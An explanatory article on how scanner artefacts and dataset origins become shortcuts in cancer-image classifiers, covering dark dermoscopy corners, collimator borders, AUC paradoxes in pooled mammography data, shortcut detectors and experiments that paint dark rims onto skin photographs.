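# Scanner artefacts as shortcuts in cancer-image classifiers, and tests of whether a classifier uses lesion shape

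## How equipment marks an image, and how a classifier comes to use the mark

An image classifier is a program that takes a picture and returns a score for each label in a fixed set. In cancer imaging, the picture may be a mammogram, a CT or MRI scan, an ultrasound frame or a magnified photograph of a mole, and the score is an estimate of the probability that the patient has cancer. Most current classifiers are deep neural networks, programs with millions of adjustable numbers ("weights") that developers fit to thousands of images with known diagnoses. Developers don't specify what a tumour looks like, so the network learns only from the pixels and the labels.

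The imaging device, its settings and the software that turns raw measurements into a picture all leave traces in the image, called artefacts. An artefact matters little to a classifier if it appears equally often with and without disease. But if the artefact and the disease are correlated in the training images, for instance because a hospital used one machine for its cancer patients and another for screening, a network can score well by detecting which machine was used.

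In *Shortcut Learning in Deep Neural Networks*, Geirhos, Jacobsen and colleagues (2020) define a shortcut as a decision rule that performs well on standard benchmarks but fails under more challenging conditions, such as real-world use. The term usually also covers the cue the rule relies on, which predicts the label in the training data but has no stable link to the disease. *Mitigating Shortcut Learning via Feature Disentanglement in Medical Imaging* (2026) lists "spurious correlations", "confounders" and "Clever Hans behavior" as other names for the phenomenon. Clever Hans was a horse that seemed to do arithmetic but was watching its questioner.

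### Dark borders, shading and bands

A dermatoscope is a magnifier that a dermatologist holds against the skin to see structures below the surface. Its lens is round and the photograph is rectangular, so the corners, and sometimes the whole rim, come out dark. In *Dermoscopic Dark Corner Artifacts Removal*, Pewton, Cassidy and colleagues (2023) attribute the presence and degree of this dark corner artefact mainly to device calibration, camera zoom and later processing, all of which the dermatologist controls. Zooming in removes the rim, unless the lesion is too large to fit the narrower view. This is one plausible way the rim could become associated with melanoma, since dermatologists treat large size as a warning sign.

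Dark corners are associated with melanoma in public data. Pewton and colleagues took a collection balanced between melanoma and other lesions and pulled out every image with dark corners. They found 2,062 melanomas and had to add 1,493 non-melanoma images to match them, which implies that the original set had 569 non-melanoma images with dark corners. Experiments that add or remove the dark corners can test whether classifiers use them.

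The dark border on an X-ray comes from the collimator, a set of metal plates near the tube that keeps the beam on the part of the body being examined. The collimator defines a rectangular field on the detector, as Badal (2021) explains in *Method to measure the size of a radiographic field*. In *A Realistic Collimated X-Ray Image Simulation Pipeline*, El-Zein, Eckert and colleagues (2024) estimate that 2–4% of the primary intensity still reaches the area in the collimator's shadow, and that photons deflected inside the patient can add another 1.2–2%. The border has a soft edge because the rays come from a small spot rather than a single point.

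The shadow is also grainy because fewer photons reach the detector there. Photons arrive at random, so the signal-to-noise ratio grows with the square root of their number. If the plates let through a fraction α of the beam, the ratio in the shadow is √α times its value in the open field, or about 17% of that value when α is 3%. El-Zein and colleagues add that practical constraints, such as having to image a bedridden patient, can leave the border rotated or distorted. A crooked border may therefore mark a bedside image, and patients who need bedside imaging tend to be sicker.

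MRI scanners produce gradual shading across an image because their receiver coils are less sensitive to radio signals from tissue farther away, and because the radio field they transmit is uneven. The measured signal at each point is approximately the true signal multiplied by a factor that changes slowly across the image. In a breast scan, tissue near the coil looks brighter than the same kind of tissue near the chest wall. Correction software removes some of the shading, and the rest depends on the coil, the strength of the magnet and the software.

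Beam hardening adds dark bands to CT images. The scanner measures how strongly each part of the body weakens an X-ray beam of photons with many energies. Dense material such as bone absorbs the low-energy photons first. The remaining beam has a higher average energy and passes more easily through whatever lies beyond, so the reconstruction assigns values that are too low along that path. *Pros and Cons of Dual-Energy CT Systems*, a review for radiologists, describes dark bands and streaks beside dense objects. The patient's bone causes the artefact, but the tissue that appears dark is no less dense than the tissue around it, and the severity varies with the scan settings and reconstruction method.

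Many marks are far less visible. Noise depends on the dose and the detector. Sharpness depends on the size of the X-ray spot, the spacing of the detector elements and, in CT, the mathematical filter used in reconstruction. Manufacturers then apply their own edge enhancement, noise suppression and brightness curves before anyone sees the image. In *Shortcut Learning in Medical Image Segmentation*, Lin, Weng and colleagues (2024) describe a distinctive "style" that a hospital's scanners and protocols give its images.

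A classifier can rely on such a style. Studies cited in *Localising Shortcut Learning in Pixel Space via Ordinal Scoring Correlations* (2025) found diagnostic models exploiting the acquisition site of chest X-rays and the manufacturer of MRI scanners. Another study it cites showed that networks can predict a patient's race from several kinds of scan in which human experts see no sign of it. Looking at the images is therefore a poor way to rule out a cue. To imitate device traces in a controlled way, Boland, Tsaftaris and Dahdouh (2025), in *Preventing Shortcut Learning in Medical Image Analysis through Intermediate Layer Knowledge Distillation*, added random noise between 0 and 0.15 to every pixel of skin photographs and chest X-rays. They had to exaggerate the noise for the printed illustration.

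A dark region in an ultrasound image can reflect the properties of a tumour, so dark regions should not automatically be treated as suspect. Some breast tumours have a dark stripe behind them, called an acoustic shadow. The probe sends sound into the breast, and the machine builds the picture from the echoes, amplifying later ones to make up for the loss that ordinary tissue would cause. A tumour with much fibrous tissue absorbs and scatters more sound than ordinary tissue, so the echoes from behind it are too weak and the area looks dark. A fluid-filled cyst weakens the sound less, so the area behind it looks bright.

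The shadow is physically similar to a beam-hardening band, because in both cases an object distorts the signal from whatever lies beyond it. But the shadow carries information about the tumour. Radiologists use it as one sign among several, knowing that scars and some benign lumps cast shadows and that some cancers do not. A classifier that responds to the shadow may be doing the same. A cue is spurious if it has no stable link to the disease, and measuring how dark the shadow is cannot show whether that link exists.

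### Why training picks up the mark

Training begins with random weights. The network produces a probability p of cancer for each image, and a loss function compares it with the true label. The usual loss, cross-entropy, is −ln p for an image with cancer and −ln(1 − p) for an image without, so confident wrong answers produce the largest losses. An optimiser then shifts every weight slightly in the direction that lowers the average loss, and the cycle repeats many thousands of times. Nothing in the formula refers to tumours, so the network can learn to use any pattern in the pixels that lowers the loss.

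A constructed example shows how much a scanner alone can contribute. Suppose that a hospital has 1,000 training images from two machines.

| | Cancer | No cancer | Total |
|---|---|---|---|
| Scanner A | 400 | 100 | 500 |
| Scanner B | 100 | 400 | 500 |

A network that has learned nothing outputs 0.5 for every patient, at an average loss of 0.69. If it learns only to tell the scanners apart, and outputs 0.8 for A and 0.2 for B, the loss falls to 0.50. A scanner's grain is present in every patch of every image, so a few simple filters can detect it. To reduce the loss as much by using the lesion, the network would have to find a small region, follow its margin and tell a ragged edge from a smooth one.

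The remaining loss comes largely from the 200 images in which the scanner predicts the wrong label, and there the lesion would still help. A network can therefore combine a shortcut with the real signal, but how far it does so is hard to predict. Geirhos and colleagues note that cross-entropy encourages networks to stop learning once they have found a simple predictor, and they attribute the outcome to the combination of architecture, training data, loss function and optimiser. The more closely a cue tracks the label, the less a network gains by learning other features. *Uncovering and Correcting Shortcut Learning in Machine Learning Models* (Nauta, Walsh and colleagues, 2021) examined an archive of skin images in which the link was very close. Coloured calibration patches lay beside 8,973 of 19,298 benign lesions (46%) and none of the 2,506 malignant ones.

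### What the usual scores show

Three measures recur in this literature. Sensitivity is the share of diseased cases that the model labels positive, and specificity is the share of healthy cases that it labels negative. Both depend on the score threshold for a positive label. The AUC (area under the receiver operating characteristic curve) doesn't depend on a chosen threshold. It is the probability that a random diseased case gets a higher score than a random healthy one, with ties counting half. An AUC of 0.5 is chance level, and 1.0 is perfect ranking.

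The model that uses only the scanner scores fairly well on all three measures. It flags every case from A, which catches 400 of the 500 cancers, a sensitivity of 80%. It clears every case from B, which includes 400 of the 500 healthy cases, a specificity of 80%. For the AUC, draw one cancer and one healthy case at random. With probability 0.8 × 0.8 = 0.64, the cancer comes from A and the healthy case from B, and the model ranks them correctly. With probability 0.32, both come from the same scanner and tie. Ties count as half, so the AUC is 0.64 + 0.16 = 0.80. Within either scanner, the model gives every patient the same score, so every pair ties and the AUC is 0.50.

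An ordinary test would miss this, because developers usually test on a random part of their images, which has the same two scanners in the same proportions. To illustrate the problem, Geirhos and colleagues trained a toy network to tell stars from moons. The stars were always at the top right or bottom left, and the moons were always at the top left or bottom right. The network did very well on new pictures with the same layout but no better than chance when the positions changed, because it had learned position instead of shape. They also describe a medical case that closely resembles the scanner example. A pneumonia detector had learned to identify hospital systems, for instance from a metal token visible on the X-ray, and combined that with each hospital's rate of pneumonia.

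Lin and colleagues distinguish this failure from overfitting, in which a model memorises random noise peculiar to its training images. An overfitted model does badly even on held-out images from the same source, whereas a model with a shortcut fails only under a distribution shift, when the images it receives later differ from those it was trained on. If the hospital in the example retires scanner B and scans everyone on A, the model flags every patient, and specificity drops from 80% to zero.

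Tests on data from elsewhere can expose a classifier that relies on equipment marks, if the new data break the link between those marks and the diagnosis. Such tests remain uncommon. Phuntsho, Abdullah and colleagues (2026), in *Adaptation of Foundation Models in Medical Image Analysis*, reviewed 705 studies that adapted large pretrained models to medical images and could confirm independent external validation in 173 (24.5%).

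An easier check is to compute the AUC separately for each group of images. Jiménez-Sánchez, Juodelyte and colleagues (2022) did this in *Detecting Shortcuts in Medical Images* for a network that detects pneumothorax, a collapsed lung. Many patients in such datasets are already being treated with a chest drain. The AUC was 0.81 on a mixture of cases, 0.85 when every pneumothorax image showed a drain and 0.77 when none did. The same calculation can be used for scanner artefacts.

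Real scanner imbalances can be as large as the constructed one. *Look What the Probes Dragged In! Real-World Chest X-ray Shortcuts in MedCLIP* (Pedersen, Sydendal and colleagues, 2026) uses PadChest, a Spanish collection of chest X-rays from two makes of machine. In the paper's training set, pneumothorax appears in 29 of 34,683 images from one make and 219 of 34,439 from the other. A model that used only the make would reach an AUC of about 0.69 on those images.

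Pedersen and colleagues built a classifier on the image network of a pretrained model called MedCLIP. It scored 0.875 on the whole test set, but 0.852 and 0.801 on the two scanner makes separately. If the scanner contributed to the classifier's predictions, the pooled score would be higher than both separate scores, as it is here, but this evidence is thin because the 0.852 rests on four positive cases. Images from that make also carry a letter "R" in the corner, and Pedersen and colleagues say they cannot tell from their curves whether any shortcut lies in the machine's diffuse noise or in a localised mark like the letter.

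### What physicians look for, and why they change the brightness

Calling something a shortcut implies that there is another solution, which Geirhos and colleagues call the intended one. In cancer imaging, what physicians look for gives a rough idea of the intended solution. Radiologists describe a mass on a mammogram by its shape, its margin and its density, which is how white it looks beside an equal volume of normal breast tissue. An oval mass with a sharp margin is probably benign, while an irregular one with fine lines radiating from its edge is highly suspicious. Dermatologists look for asymmetry, an irregular border and uneven colour in a skin lesion, and also consider its size and any change over time.

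Lesion shape is prominent in both lists, but they also include density and colour. These are differences in pixel values, so a classifier that responds to brightness is not necessarily wrong to do so. The important distinction is between local contrast, which compares the lesion with the tissue around it, and global contrast, the overall brightness and spread of greys in the whole image, which depends largely on the equipment and the display. The lesion's outline is also not always clear. *Lesion Border Detection in Dermoscopy Images* (2010) lists low contrast with the surrounding skin, fuzzy borders and black frames among the reasons software struggles to trace a lesion.

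Radiologists change global contrast all day long. A CT scan distinguishes thousands of values, more than a screen can show or an eye can separate, so the radiologist chooses a range to spread over the available greys. This is windowing. The level is the middle of the range and the width is its extent:

grey = (value − (level − width/2)) / width

Results below 0 become black and results above 1 become white. Suppose a lesion has a value of 60 and the tissue around it has a value of 100. At level 40 and width 400, a common setting for the abdomen, the range runs from −160 to 240. The lesion gets a grey of 0.55 and the tissue 0.65, a difference of 0.10 that is easy to overlook. At level 100 and width 150, the range runs from 25 to 175. The greys are then 0.23 and 0.50, a difference of 0.27.

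The whole picture is now darker and harsher, but the outline of the lesion has not moved. This holds as long as the lesion and tissue values both stay inside the window. At level 300 and width 200, both would turn black and the outline would disappear. Within those limits, windowing changes global contrast without changing lesion shape, so a classifier that relies on shape should give nearly the same answer at both settings.

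### Encoding and reliance

That kind of test addresses a different question from whether the network has picked up an artefact at all. A network encodes a cue if the cue can be read from its internal features, the numbers that its layers compute. The standard tool for checking this is a linear probe, a simple classifier that researchers train on those features while the network stays fixed. If the probe can identify the scanner from the features, the network encodes the scanner. The output may still not depend on the scanner, because features carry a good deal of information to which the final layer gives no weight.

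A network relies on a cue if changing the cue changes the output, which probes alone cannot show. Pedersen and colleagues attached 17 probes at successive depths of the MedCLIP network, trained them to detect disease rather than the make of scanner, and compared their confidence on images from the two makes. They did not alter the scanner's marks in an image to see whether the output changed, so the confidence curves can suggest reliance but not demonstrate it.

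Nauta and colleagues did make the alteration, with the coloured patches. They trained a classifier on the skin archive, replaced each patch in the benign test images with artificial skin, and ran both versions through the unchanged classifier. Their measure of reliance is the average absolute change in the output:

MAD = (1/n) × Σ |P(benign, patch removed) − P(benign, patch present)|

where n is the number of images. An average of absolute values hides the direction, so they also counted how many images moved towards the wrong diagnosis and how many crossed the threshold into it. In the opposite experiment they pasted patches into malignant images, and found a significant increase in misdiagnoses.

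Any such edit can change a network's output for reasons unrelated to the cue. Covering part of an image with a grey box, an older technique, produces an input unlike anything in the training data. Nauta and colleagues therefore painted artificial skin into images that had no patch, to check that the painting alone left the output roughly unchanged.

Routine practice occasionally produces the same image with and without marks. During a fetal ultrasound, the sonographer freezes the frame and then adds text and measuring marks. Lin and colleagues ran a network that outlines organs on 110 recordings of this process and found that its outlines fluctuated even though the anatomy on the screen did not change. For the fetal head, the outlines from before and after the marks were added overlapped by 89% on average, compared with 98% for a network trained on images without marks.

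## Scanner and dataset signatures found in existing data and trained models

Few archives hold the same image with and without a mark, as the fetal ultrasound recordings do. Most researchers who work with existing data compare groups of unaltered images, such as mammograms from two hospitals or two scanner models. They measure how well a network can tell the groups apart and how its cancer scores differ between them.

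### Outside cancers added to a screening archive

Few women who attend breast screening have cancer, so developers are tempted to add cancer cases from public collections to screening archives. Hajishafiezahramini, Hamilton and colleagues (2026), in *Dataset-Origin Signatures and Shortcut Learning in Screening Mammography AI*, tested whether this helps. They started with 5,997 cases, 149 of them with cancer, from the screening programme of Newfoundland and Labrador in Canada. The paper gives the share with cancer as 1.29%, but its counts work out at 2.5%, and *TRUST* (2026), which uses the same archive, gives the same counts. According to *Full Field Digital Mammography Dataset from a Population Screening Program* (2024), biopsies confirmed every cancer in the archive, and every woman in the normal group stayed free of cancer for at least two years.

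The outside cancers came from CMMD, a Chinese collection of digital mammograms, and CBIS-DDSM, a collection of scanned film mammograms. All the negative exams still came from Newfoundland. The team froze a network already trained on mammograms and trained only a small final layer to turn its features into a cancer score.

For every image, software applied the brightness conversion stored with it, rescaled the pixel values from 0 (darkest) to 1 (brightest), cropped the picture to the breast, blacked out everything else and mirrored right breasts to match left ones. Each version of the classifier then scored the same Newfoundland test images, using a threshold fixed on the first version.

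| Cancers used in training | AUC (95% interval) | Sensitivity |
|---|---|---|
| Newfoundland only | 0.737 (0.686–0.785) | 0.66 |
| Newfoundland and CMMD | 0.644 (0.582–0.703) | 0.55 |
| Newfoundland and CBIS-DDSM | 0.640 (0.576–0.695) | 0.55 |
| All three | 0.620 (0.550–0.684) | 0.53 |

All three drops are statistically significant, although the test treats the four views of each woman as independent, which makes the p-values too small. The intervals are wide because the test set, a fifth of the cases, has only about 30 women with cancer. Hajishafiezahramini and colleagues also stress that performance fell further with each added source, but the three lower scores are too close together to support that.

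They then trained a final layer on the same frozen network, with the same image preparation, to identify which collection an image came from. It correctly classified at least 98.8% of the images in each collection, with an average AUC of 0.9998. Stretching every image to the same range evidently doesn't make the collections alike. Film grain, detector noise and the manufacturer's contrast curve all remain afterwards.

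But datasets differ in more than equipment. *Domain generalization in deep learning-based mass detection in mammography* (2022) separates acquisition shift, which comes from scanners and protocols, from covariate shift, which comes from differences in factors such as age and breast density. The outside collections also contain no normal screening exams, whereas most of the Newfoundland women are healthy, so a network could partly identify the source from the lesions. Image preparation can also add a cue. In *Skull-stripping induces shortcut learning in MRI-based Alzheimer's disease classification* (2025), removing the skull from brain scans with software led a network to use brain volume.

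Hajishafiezahramini and colleagues conclude that the added cancers pushed the classifier towards detecting the source of an image instead of disease. This is plausible because every CMMD image in training was positive, so a network that recognised CMMD images could label them all correctly without using the lesion. But if the classifier learned this shortcut, its AUC should rise sharply on a test set that mixes CMMD cancers with Newfoundland negatives, where the shortcut works. If half the cancers in such a set came from CMMD and the classifier ranked all the CMMD cancers above every negative, the AUC would be about 0.82.

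The team ran this test and got 0.653. The mixed tests with CBIS-DDSM and with both collections gave 0.651 and 0.648. Hajishafiezahramini and colleagues read these scores as further evidence that outside data doesn't help, but the scores are also evidence against the source as the explanation. The actual explanation is unclear, because the outside collections consist largely of clearly visible lesions, and a classifier that looked at lesions should also have given those higher scores. The experiment shows that the features encode the source but leaves open whether the cancer score depends on it.

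### Why a pooled AUC can exceed both of its parts

An earlier study found the inflation that is missing from the Newfoundland results. In *Problems and shortcuts in deep learning for screening mammography*, Tsue, Mombourquette and colleagues (2023) trained a network on mammograms from the US and the UK. Washington University in St. Louis supplied 120,112 exams with 3,467 cancers. OPTIMAM, a British research database with an unusually high share of cancers, supplied 16,693 exams with 5,655 cancers. On held-out screening exams, the AUC was 0.838 for the US and 0.892 for the UK, but 0.945 for the two combined. Tsue and colleagues call this the AUC paradox.

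The paradox arises because the AUC is the share of correctly ranked pairs, each made of one exam with cancer and one without, and pooling adds pairs that mix the two countries. The US test set had 102 exams with cancer and 11,491 without, and the UK test set had 590 with and 1,290 without. So 85% of the exams with cancer were British and 90% of those without were American, which means that 77% of all pairs compared a British exam with cancer to an American exam without.

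| Exam with cancer | Exam without cancer | Share of pairs | Ranked correctly, original network | Ranked correctly, balanced network |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| UK | US | 77% | 0.98 | 0.93 |
| US | US | 13% | 0.838 | 0.861 |
| UK | UK | 9% | 0.892 | 0.918 |
| US | UK | 1% | 0.61 | 0.84 |

Tsue and colleagues report the figures within each country and the difference between the two cross-country rows (0.367 for the original network, 0.092 for the balanced one). The cross-country values can be calculated from these numbers and the pooled AUC.

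The original network gave British exams higher scores whether or not they showed cancer. This improves the ranking of pairs in the first row and worsens it in the last, but the first row has about fifty times as many pairs. The pooled AUC is therefore close to 0.98, even though the network often ranked a British woman without cancer above an American woman with it.

Tsue and colleagues also derive the general rule. Suppose that in dataset 0 the scores of cancer-free exams follow a normal distribution with mean 0 and standard deviation 1, and those of cancers follow the same curve centred on a. The AUC is then T = Φ(a/√2), where Φ is the cumulative normal distribution. In dataset 1 the network adds a bonus m to every score, which leaves the AUC within that dataset at T. If dataset 1 holds a share p₁ of all the cancers and a share p₀ of all the cancer-free exams, then

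pooled AUC − T = (1 − p₀) p₁ [Φ((a + m)/√2) − T] + p₀ (1 − p₁) [Φ((a − m)/√2) − T]

For a positive bonus, the first bracket is a gain and the second a loss. The gain easily outweighs the loss when the favoured dataset has most of the cancers and few of the cancer-free exams, as the British one did. When both datasets have the same proportion of cancers, the brackets have equal weight and the loss is larger, so a strong bonus lowers the pooled AUC below T. A pooled score can therefore understate or overstate a network's performance.

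To remove the incentive, the team retrained the network on equal numbers of cancers from both countries, and equal numbers of cancer-free exams. The AUC rose to 0.861 in the US and 0.918 in the UK, while the pooled AUC fell from 0.945 to 0.920. A developer who looked only at the pooled figure would have kept the worse network. (The improvement within each country is less certain than the fall in bias, because the intervals overlap.)

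This is better evidence of reliance than the Newfoundland origin test. The advantage of British exams shrank when the training mix changed and the test images stayed the same, so the original network must have learned much of that advantage from the mix. The comparison doesn't show which cue the network used. Nearly all the screening exams in both countries came from the same two models of Hologic machine, but a network could still identify an exam's country with an AUC of 0.954. Differences in settings, processing or the women themselves must therefore contribute, and the British women were about six years older on average.

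### Markers, exam types and scanner models

Mammograms often carry view markers, which are letters or symbols in the corner that record which breast is shown and from what angle. Tsue and colleagues blanked out all the breast tissue and trained a network to predict cancer from the markers alone. Its AUC was 0.691 on the US images, where cancer was about twice as common in images without a marker (2.6% against 1.2%), and 0.542 on the UK images, where the difference was small. Other researchers have trained models on CT images that contain only noise.

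When the breast is hidden, a network has only the markers to use, so this test shows just that the markers offered a usable cue. The team didn't measure how much a network would rely on the markers when the breast was visible. They deleted everything outside the breast before training the other networks, so the markers can't explain the pooled 0.945.

Exam type produced a second paradox, in which the balanced network had a higher AUC on screening and diagnostic exams together (0.903) than on screening exams (0.861) or diagnostic exams (0.862) alone. Women have a diagnostic mammogram when something already looks or feels suspicious, and in the US test data 10.2% of those exams showed cancer, against 0.9% of screening exams. Training only on screening exams raised the US screening AUC to 0.882, even though it excluded 2,617 of the 3,467 US training cancers. The diagnostic AUC fell to 0.809.

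Exam type is a borderline case of a shortcut. Its link to cancer is real and fairly stable because doctors choose the exam based on how strongly they suspect cancer, and Tsue and colleagues accept that one could call it a valid signal. But it can't help find cancer among women who have all come for screening.

The evidence is weaker for the scanner itself. Cancer was more common in exams from the newer of the two Hologic machines, in both the US (1.2% against 0.3%) and the UK (64.4% against 29.8%), and the network trained on screening exams generally gave that machine's exams higher scores. The AUC for cancers from the newer machine against cancer-free exams from the older one differed from the AUC for the reverse pairing by 0.083 in the US and 0.102 in the UK, far less than the 0.367 difference between countries. Pooling the two machines' exams produced no paradox, since the US pooled AUC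 of 0.882 lay between the AUCs for the older machine (0.925) and the newer one (0.860), and the UK pooled AUC of 0.919 matched that of the older machine.

The absence of the paradox is weak evidence about the size of the bias, because the test sets were so unbalanced. Only 87 of the 1,880 UK exams came from the newer machine, so higher scores for that machine could help in only about 9% of the UK pairs. In the US, only 14 cancers came from the older machine. The higher scores might also have a cause other than bias, such as tumours that show up better on the newer machine or clinics that sent different women to it. Ruling this out requires changing the scanner's marks in an image while leaving the breast unchanged.

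A network trained to identify the machine reached an AUC of 0.978, yet the cancer scores differed only mildly between the two machines. How easily a network can identify an image's source is therefore a poor guide to how much the diagnosis depends on that source. A linear probe on the cancer network's features identified the machine with an AUC of only 0.680, so much of the signature in the images had not reached those features in a form the probe could detect. The company Whiterabbit AI funded the study, and all the training and test exams came from the same two sources.

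### Contrast and sharpness in chest X-rays

All these comparisons require a label such as the country or the machine, but an archive assembled from many places may lack such labels, or the labels may not capture what differs. In *Training certified detectives to track down the intrinsic shortcuts*, Zhang, Griner and colleagues (2023) built networks to test directly whether contrast or sharpness is associated with the diagnosis in a set of images. They studied COVID-19, but global contrast and sharpness also vary between scanners in cancer imaging.

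Zhang and colleagues randomly split 46,894 normal chest X-rays into two halves, changed the contrast of one half, and trained a network to tell the halves apart. Because the X-rays were all normal and the split was random, the network could only learn the contrast. They trained a second set of networks to detect sharpness in the same way. They call these networks "shortcut detectives", and each had to pass two tests before use.

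The team first tested the detectors on a collection from Henry Ford Health in which the patients with and without COVID-19 came from the same hospitals over the same months, so the detectors should separate the two groups no better than chance. Pneumonia whitens the lungs, so a detector that mistook disease for a change in contrast would score above chance. Across five network designs, the contrast detectors scored between 0.47 and 0.49 and the sharpness detectors between 0.49 and 0.56. The team then altered the contrast or sharpness of one diagnostic group in that collection, and every detector separated the groups perfectly.

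The researchers then examined other collections. An AUC well above or below 0.5 means the property differs between patients with and without the disease.

| Collection | Sharpness detective | Contrast detective |
|---|---|---|
| COVIDx (public, compiled by computer scientists) | 0.84 | 0.81 |
| University of Wisconsin | 0.50 | 0.53 |
| BIMCV (11 Spanish hospitals) | 0.47 | 0.56 |
| MIDRC (many institutions) | 0.45 | 0.53 |

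Zhang and colleagues consider the last three free of these shortcuts. Some of the scores differ measurably from 0.5, but the sharpness detectors' scores were about as far from 0.5 in the first test. The detectors also separated real X-rays from synthetic ones. The contrast score was 0.05, which is as informative as 0.95 because swapping the labels turns one into the other.

The team then trained one COVID-19 classifier on COVIDx and another on the Henry Ford images. The COVIDx classifier scored 1.00 on test images from its own collection and between 0.57 and 0.61 on the three others. The Henry Ford classifier scored 0.78 on its own collection and between 0.75 and 0.79 on the others. These results are consistent with the COVIDx classifier having learned contrast and sharpness, but COVIDx may contain other shortcuts, and the experiment doesn't separate them. The main advantage of the detectives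 is that researchers can use them to check a collection before training a classifier on it.

### What attribution maps add

An attribution map is a heat map that estimates how much each part of an image contributed to a network's output. Grad-CAM, a widely used method, takes the feature maps from one of the network's last layers, weights each by how strongly the output responds to it, and adds them up. Researchers usually check such maps one at a time for suspicious hot spots, which can reveal a visible shortcut, such as a metal token in a corner, but not a cue that people can't see.

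*Localising Shortcut Learning in Pixel Space* (Achara, Triantafillou and colleagues, 2025) replaced the inspection with a calculation called OSCAR. It requires three networks: the diagnostic network under test, a diagnostic network trained on balanced data, and a network that predicts the suspected cue. In the experiments the cue was the patient's sex, and the team skewed the training data so that sex and diagnosis nearly always went together.

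OSCAR divides each image into regions and ranks them by their average attribution. It then takes each region's median rank over the whole test set to produce one ranking per network. A partial correlation measures how closely the tested network's ranking follows the sex predictor's after subtracting what the balanced network's ranking explains. For fluid around the lungs on chest X-rays, the partial correlation was between 0.76 and 0.92, depending on the network and how the image was divided. It fell towards zero as the team made the training data less skewed.

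A high correlation still can't prove reliance, because two networks may use the same region for different reasons. For example, fluid around the lungs often collects at their base, where breast tissue also shades the X-ray. The maps are also estimates whose quality depends on the method. Scanner noise and global contrast affect every pixel, including those of a tumour, so a map may highlight the tumour even if the network relies on noise there.

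Achara and colleagues also tried turning down the regions OSCAR flagged. In photographs of faces, where the cue is concentrated in a few places, this raised one network's accuracy on its worst group of images from 21% to 75%. On chest X-rays, where the cue appeared to be spread out, the same network's worst-group accuracy rose from 26% to 30%, and another network's fell slightly. Most scanner marks are also spread out, so maps are likely to be least useful for them.

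In the same experiments, balancing the training data reduced the network's reliance on the patient's sex but left sex almost as easy to read from its features. A linear probe predicted sex with an AUC of 0.924 from the features of the chest X-ray network trained on skewed data, and 0.909 from those of the network trained on balanced data. The balanced network was nevertheless much more accurate on its worst group.

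### Shortcuts in the tumour's own biology

Subgroup comparisons can also expose a shortcut unrelated to equipment. The University of Warwick's March 2026 release *AI cancer tools risk “shortcut learning” rather than detecting true biology* describes an analysis of more than 8,000 patient samples from breast, colorectal, lung and endometrial cancers. The networks it covers predict biomarkers (molecular features that guide treatment) from microscope images of tumour tissue.

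One such biomarker is a mutation in the BRAF gene, which often occurs together with microsatellite instability, a build-up of errors in repetitive stretches of DNA. A network can therefore predict the mutation from the instability's effects on the tissue, but it will misclassify patients who have one without the other. Accuracy fell substantially when the researchers tested networks within a single group, such as tumours with the instability or high-grade breast cancers. For some tasks the networks reached just over 80%, compared with about 75% from the tumour's grade alone, which pathologists already record. The Pathologist's *Are AI Models Cheating in Biomarker Predictions* also lists the overall number of mutations among the cues that networks depended on.

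By the definition used for scanners, this is a shortcut but not an artefact, because the cue lies in the patient's tissue. A review, *Artificial Intelligence Models for the Detection of Microsatellite Instability from Whole-Slide Imaging* (2024), groups artefacts and co-occurring cell types together as features that happen to correlate with the label, but the two need different remedies. Standardising the scanners would not remove the BRAF shortcut, which would still fail in a hospital with identical equipment and a different mix of patients. A drop in accuracy within a subgroup is therefore not enough to show that equipment is the cause. Some of the drop may not reflect a shortcut, since tumours of the same grade resemble one another more and are harder to tell apart.

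Subgroup tests need little more than a record of the scanner, hospital or tumour grade, yet few studies report such tests. Vásquez-Venegas, Wu and colleagues (2024), in *Detecting and Mitigating the Clever Hans Effect in Medical Imaging*, reviewed 173 papers published between 2010 and 2024 and chose 37 for detailed analysis. They conclude that most machine-learning studies in medical imaging neither test for shortcut learning nor report on it. The 37 papers are about detecting or reducing shortcut learning, so their share of the 173 is not an estimate of how many studies test for it.

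## Experiments that add or remove a dark border

Comparisons between groups of images can't separate the effect of the equipment from differences between the patients. Adding a dark border to an existing photograph with software is a more direct test. The lesion and its diagnosis stay the same, so any change in the classifier's score must come from the border or from whatever it covers.

### An approved classifier and a painted rim

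In 2021, researchers tested Moleanalyzer-Pro, a commercial skin-cancer classifier with market approval, by adding dark rims to photographs. They took 233 photographs of skin lesions without dark corners, 60 malignant and 173 benign, and made three more versions of each, with a small, medium or large rim. *Dark Corner on Skin Lesion Image Dataset* (Pewton and Yap, 2022) reports that the rims covered 7%, 25% and 50% of the picture. In a square picture, a circle that touches all four edges leaves about 21% of the area dark, so the medium rim covers slightly more than that. The large rim leaves a circle about 80% as wide as the picture. The network gave each of the 932 images a malignancy score between 0 and 1, and a score above 0.5 counted as malignant.

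The small and medium rims made little difference. The large rim raised the scores, as purple surgical ink did in another test of an approved network. Specificity fell from 96.5% to 87.9% (from 6 to 21 false alarms among the 173 benign lesions), and sensitivity rose from 90.0% to 96.7% (from 54 to 58 of the 60 cancers detected). The AUC was 0.961 without a rim and 0.962 with the large one.

The increase in false alarms is statistically significant (p < 0.001). The four extra cancers could be due to chance, because an exact test on four changes gives p = 0.125 even if no cancer changed in the opposite direction.

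Whether four more detected cancers justify 15 more false alarms depends on how common cancer is. If a clinic photographed 1,000 lesions, of which 50 were malignant, the large rim would raise detected cancers from 45 to 48 and false alarms from 33 to 115 at the same error rates. The manufacturer could make such a trade deliberately by lowering the cut-off, but with the rim it results from how someone held or zoomed the camera.

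### Why the AUC stayed the same

The AUC depends only on the order of the scores. The 60 cancers and 173 benign lesions form 10,380 pairs, so an AUC difference of 0.001 corresponds to about ten pairs.

In a hypothetical example, a classifier gives three cancers scores of 0.42, 0.70 and 0.90, and three benign lesions scores of 0.10, 0.30 and 0.45. The cancer scores higher in eight of the nine pairs of a cancer and a benign lesion, so the AUC is 0.89. At a cut-off of 0.5, the classifier detects two of the three cancers and raises no false alarms. If a dark border adds 0.10 to every score, the order and the AUC stay the same, but the lowest cancer score rises to 0.52 and the highest benign score to 0.55. The classifier then detects all three cancers and raises one false alarm.

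The increase need not be the same for every lesion. Any strictly increasing function f keeps the scores in the same order, so replacing every score s with f(s) leaves the AUC unchanged. Sensitivity and specificity change whenever a score crosses the cut-off. Matching AUCs don't prove that the large rim preserved the order completely, since some pairs could have become correctly ordered while others became wrongly ordered. But a general rise in scores seems more likely than a large reshuffle whose effects on the AUC cancelled out almost exactly.

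Every image in the large-rim set had the same rim, but a clinic's images vary, so a benign lesion with a large rim can score higher than a cancer without one. If large rims were equally common among cancers and benign lesions, such misrankings would tend to lower the AUC of the mixture. If large rims were much more common among cancers, the AUC could rise, for the same reason that pooling British and American mammograms raised it.

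### Rims in public skin collections

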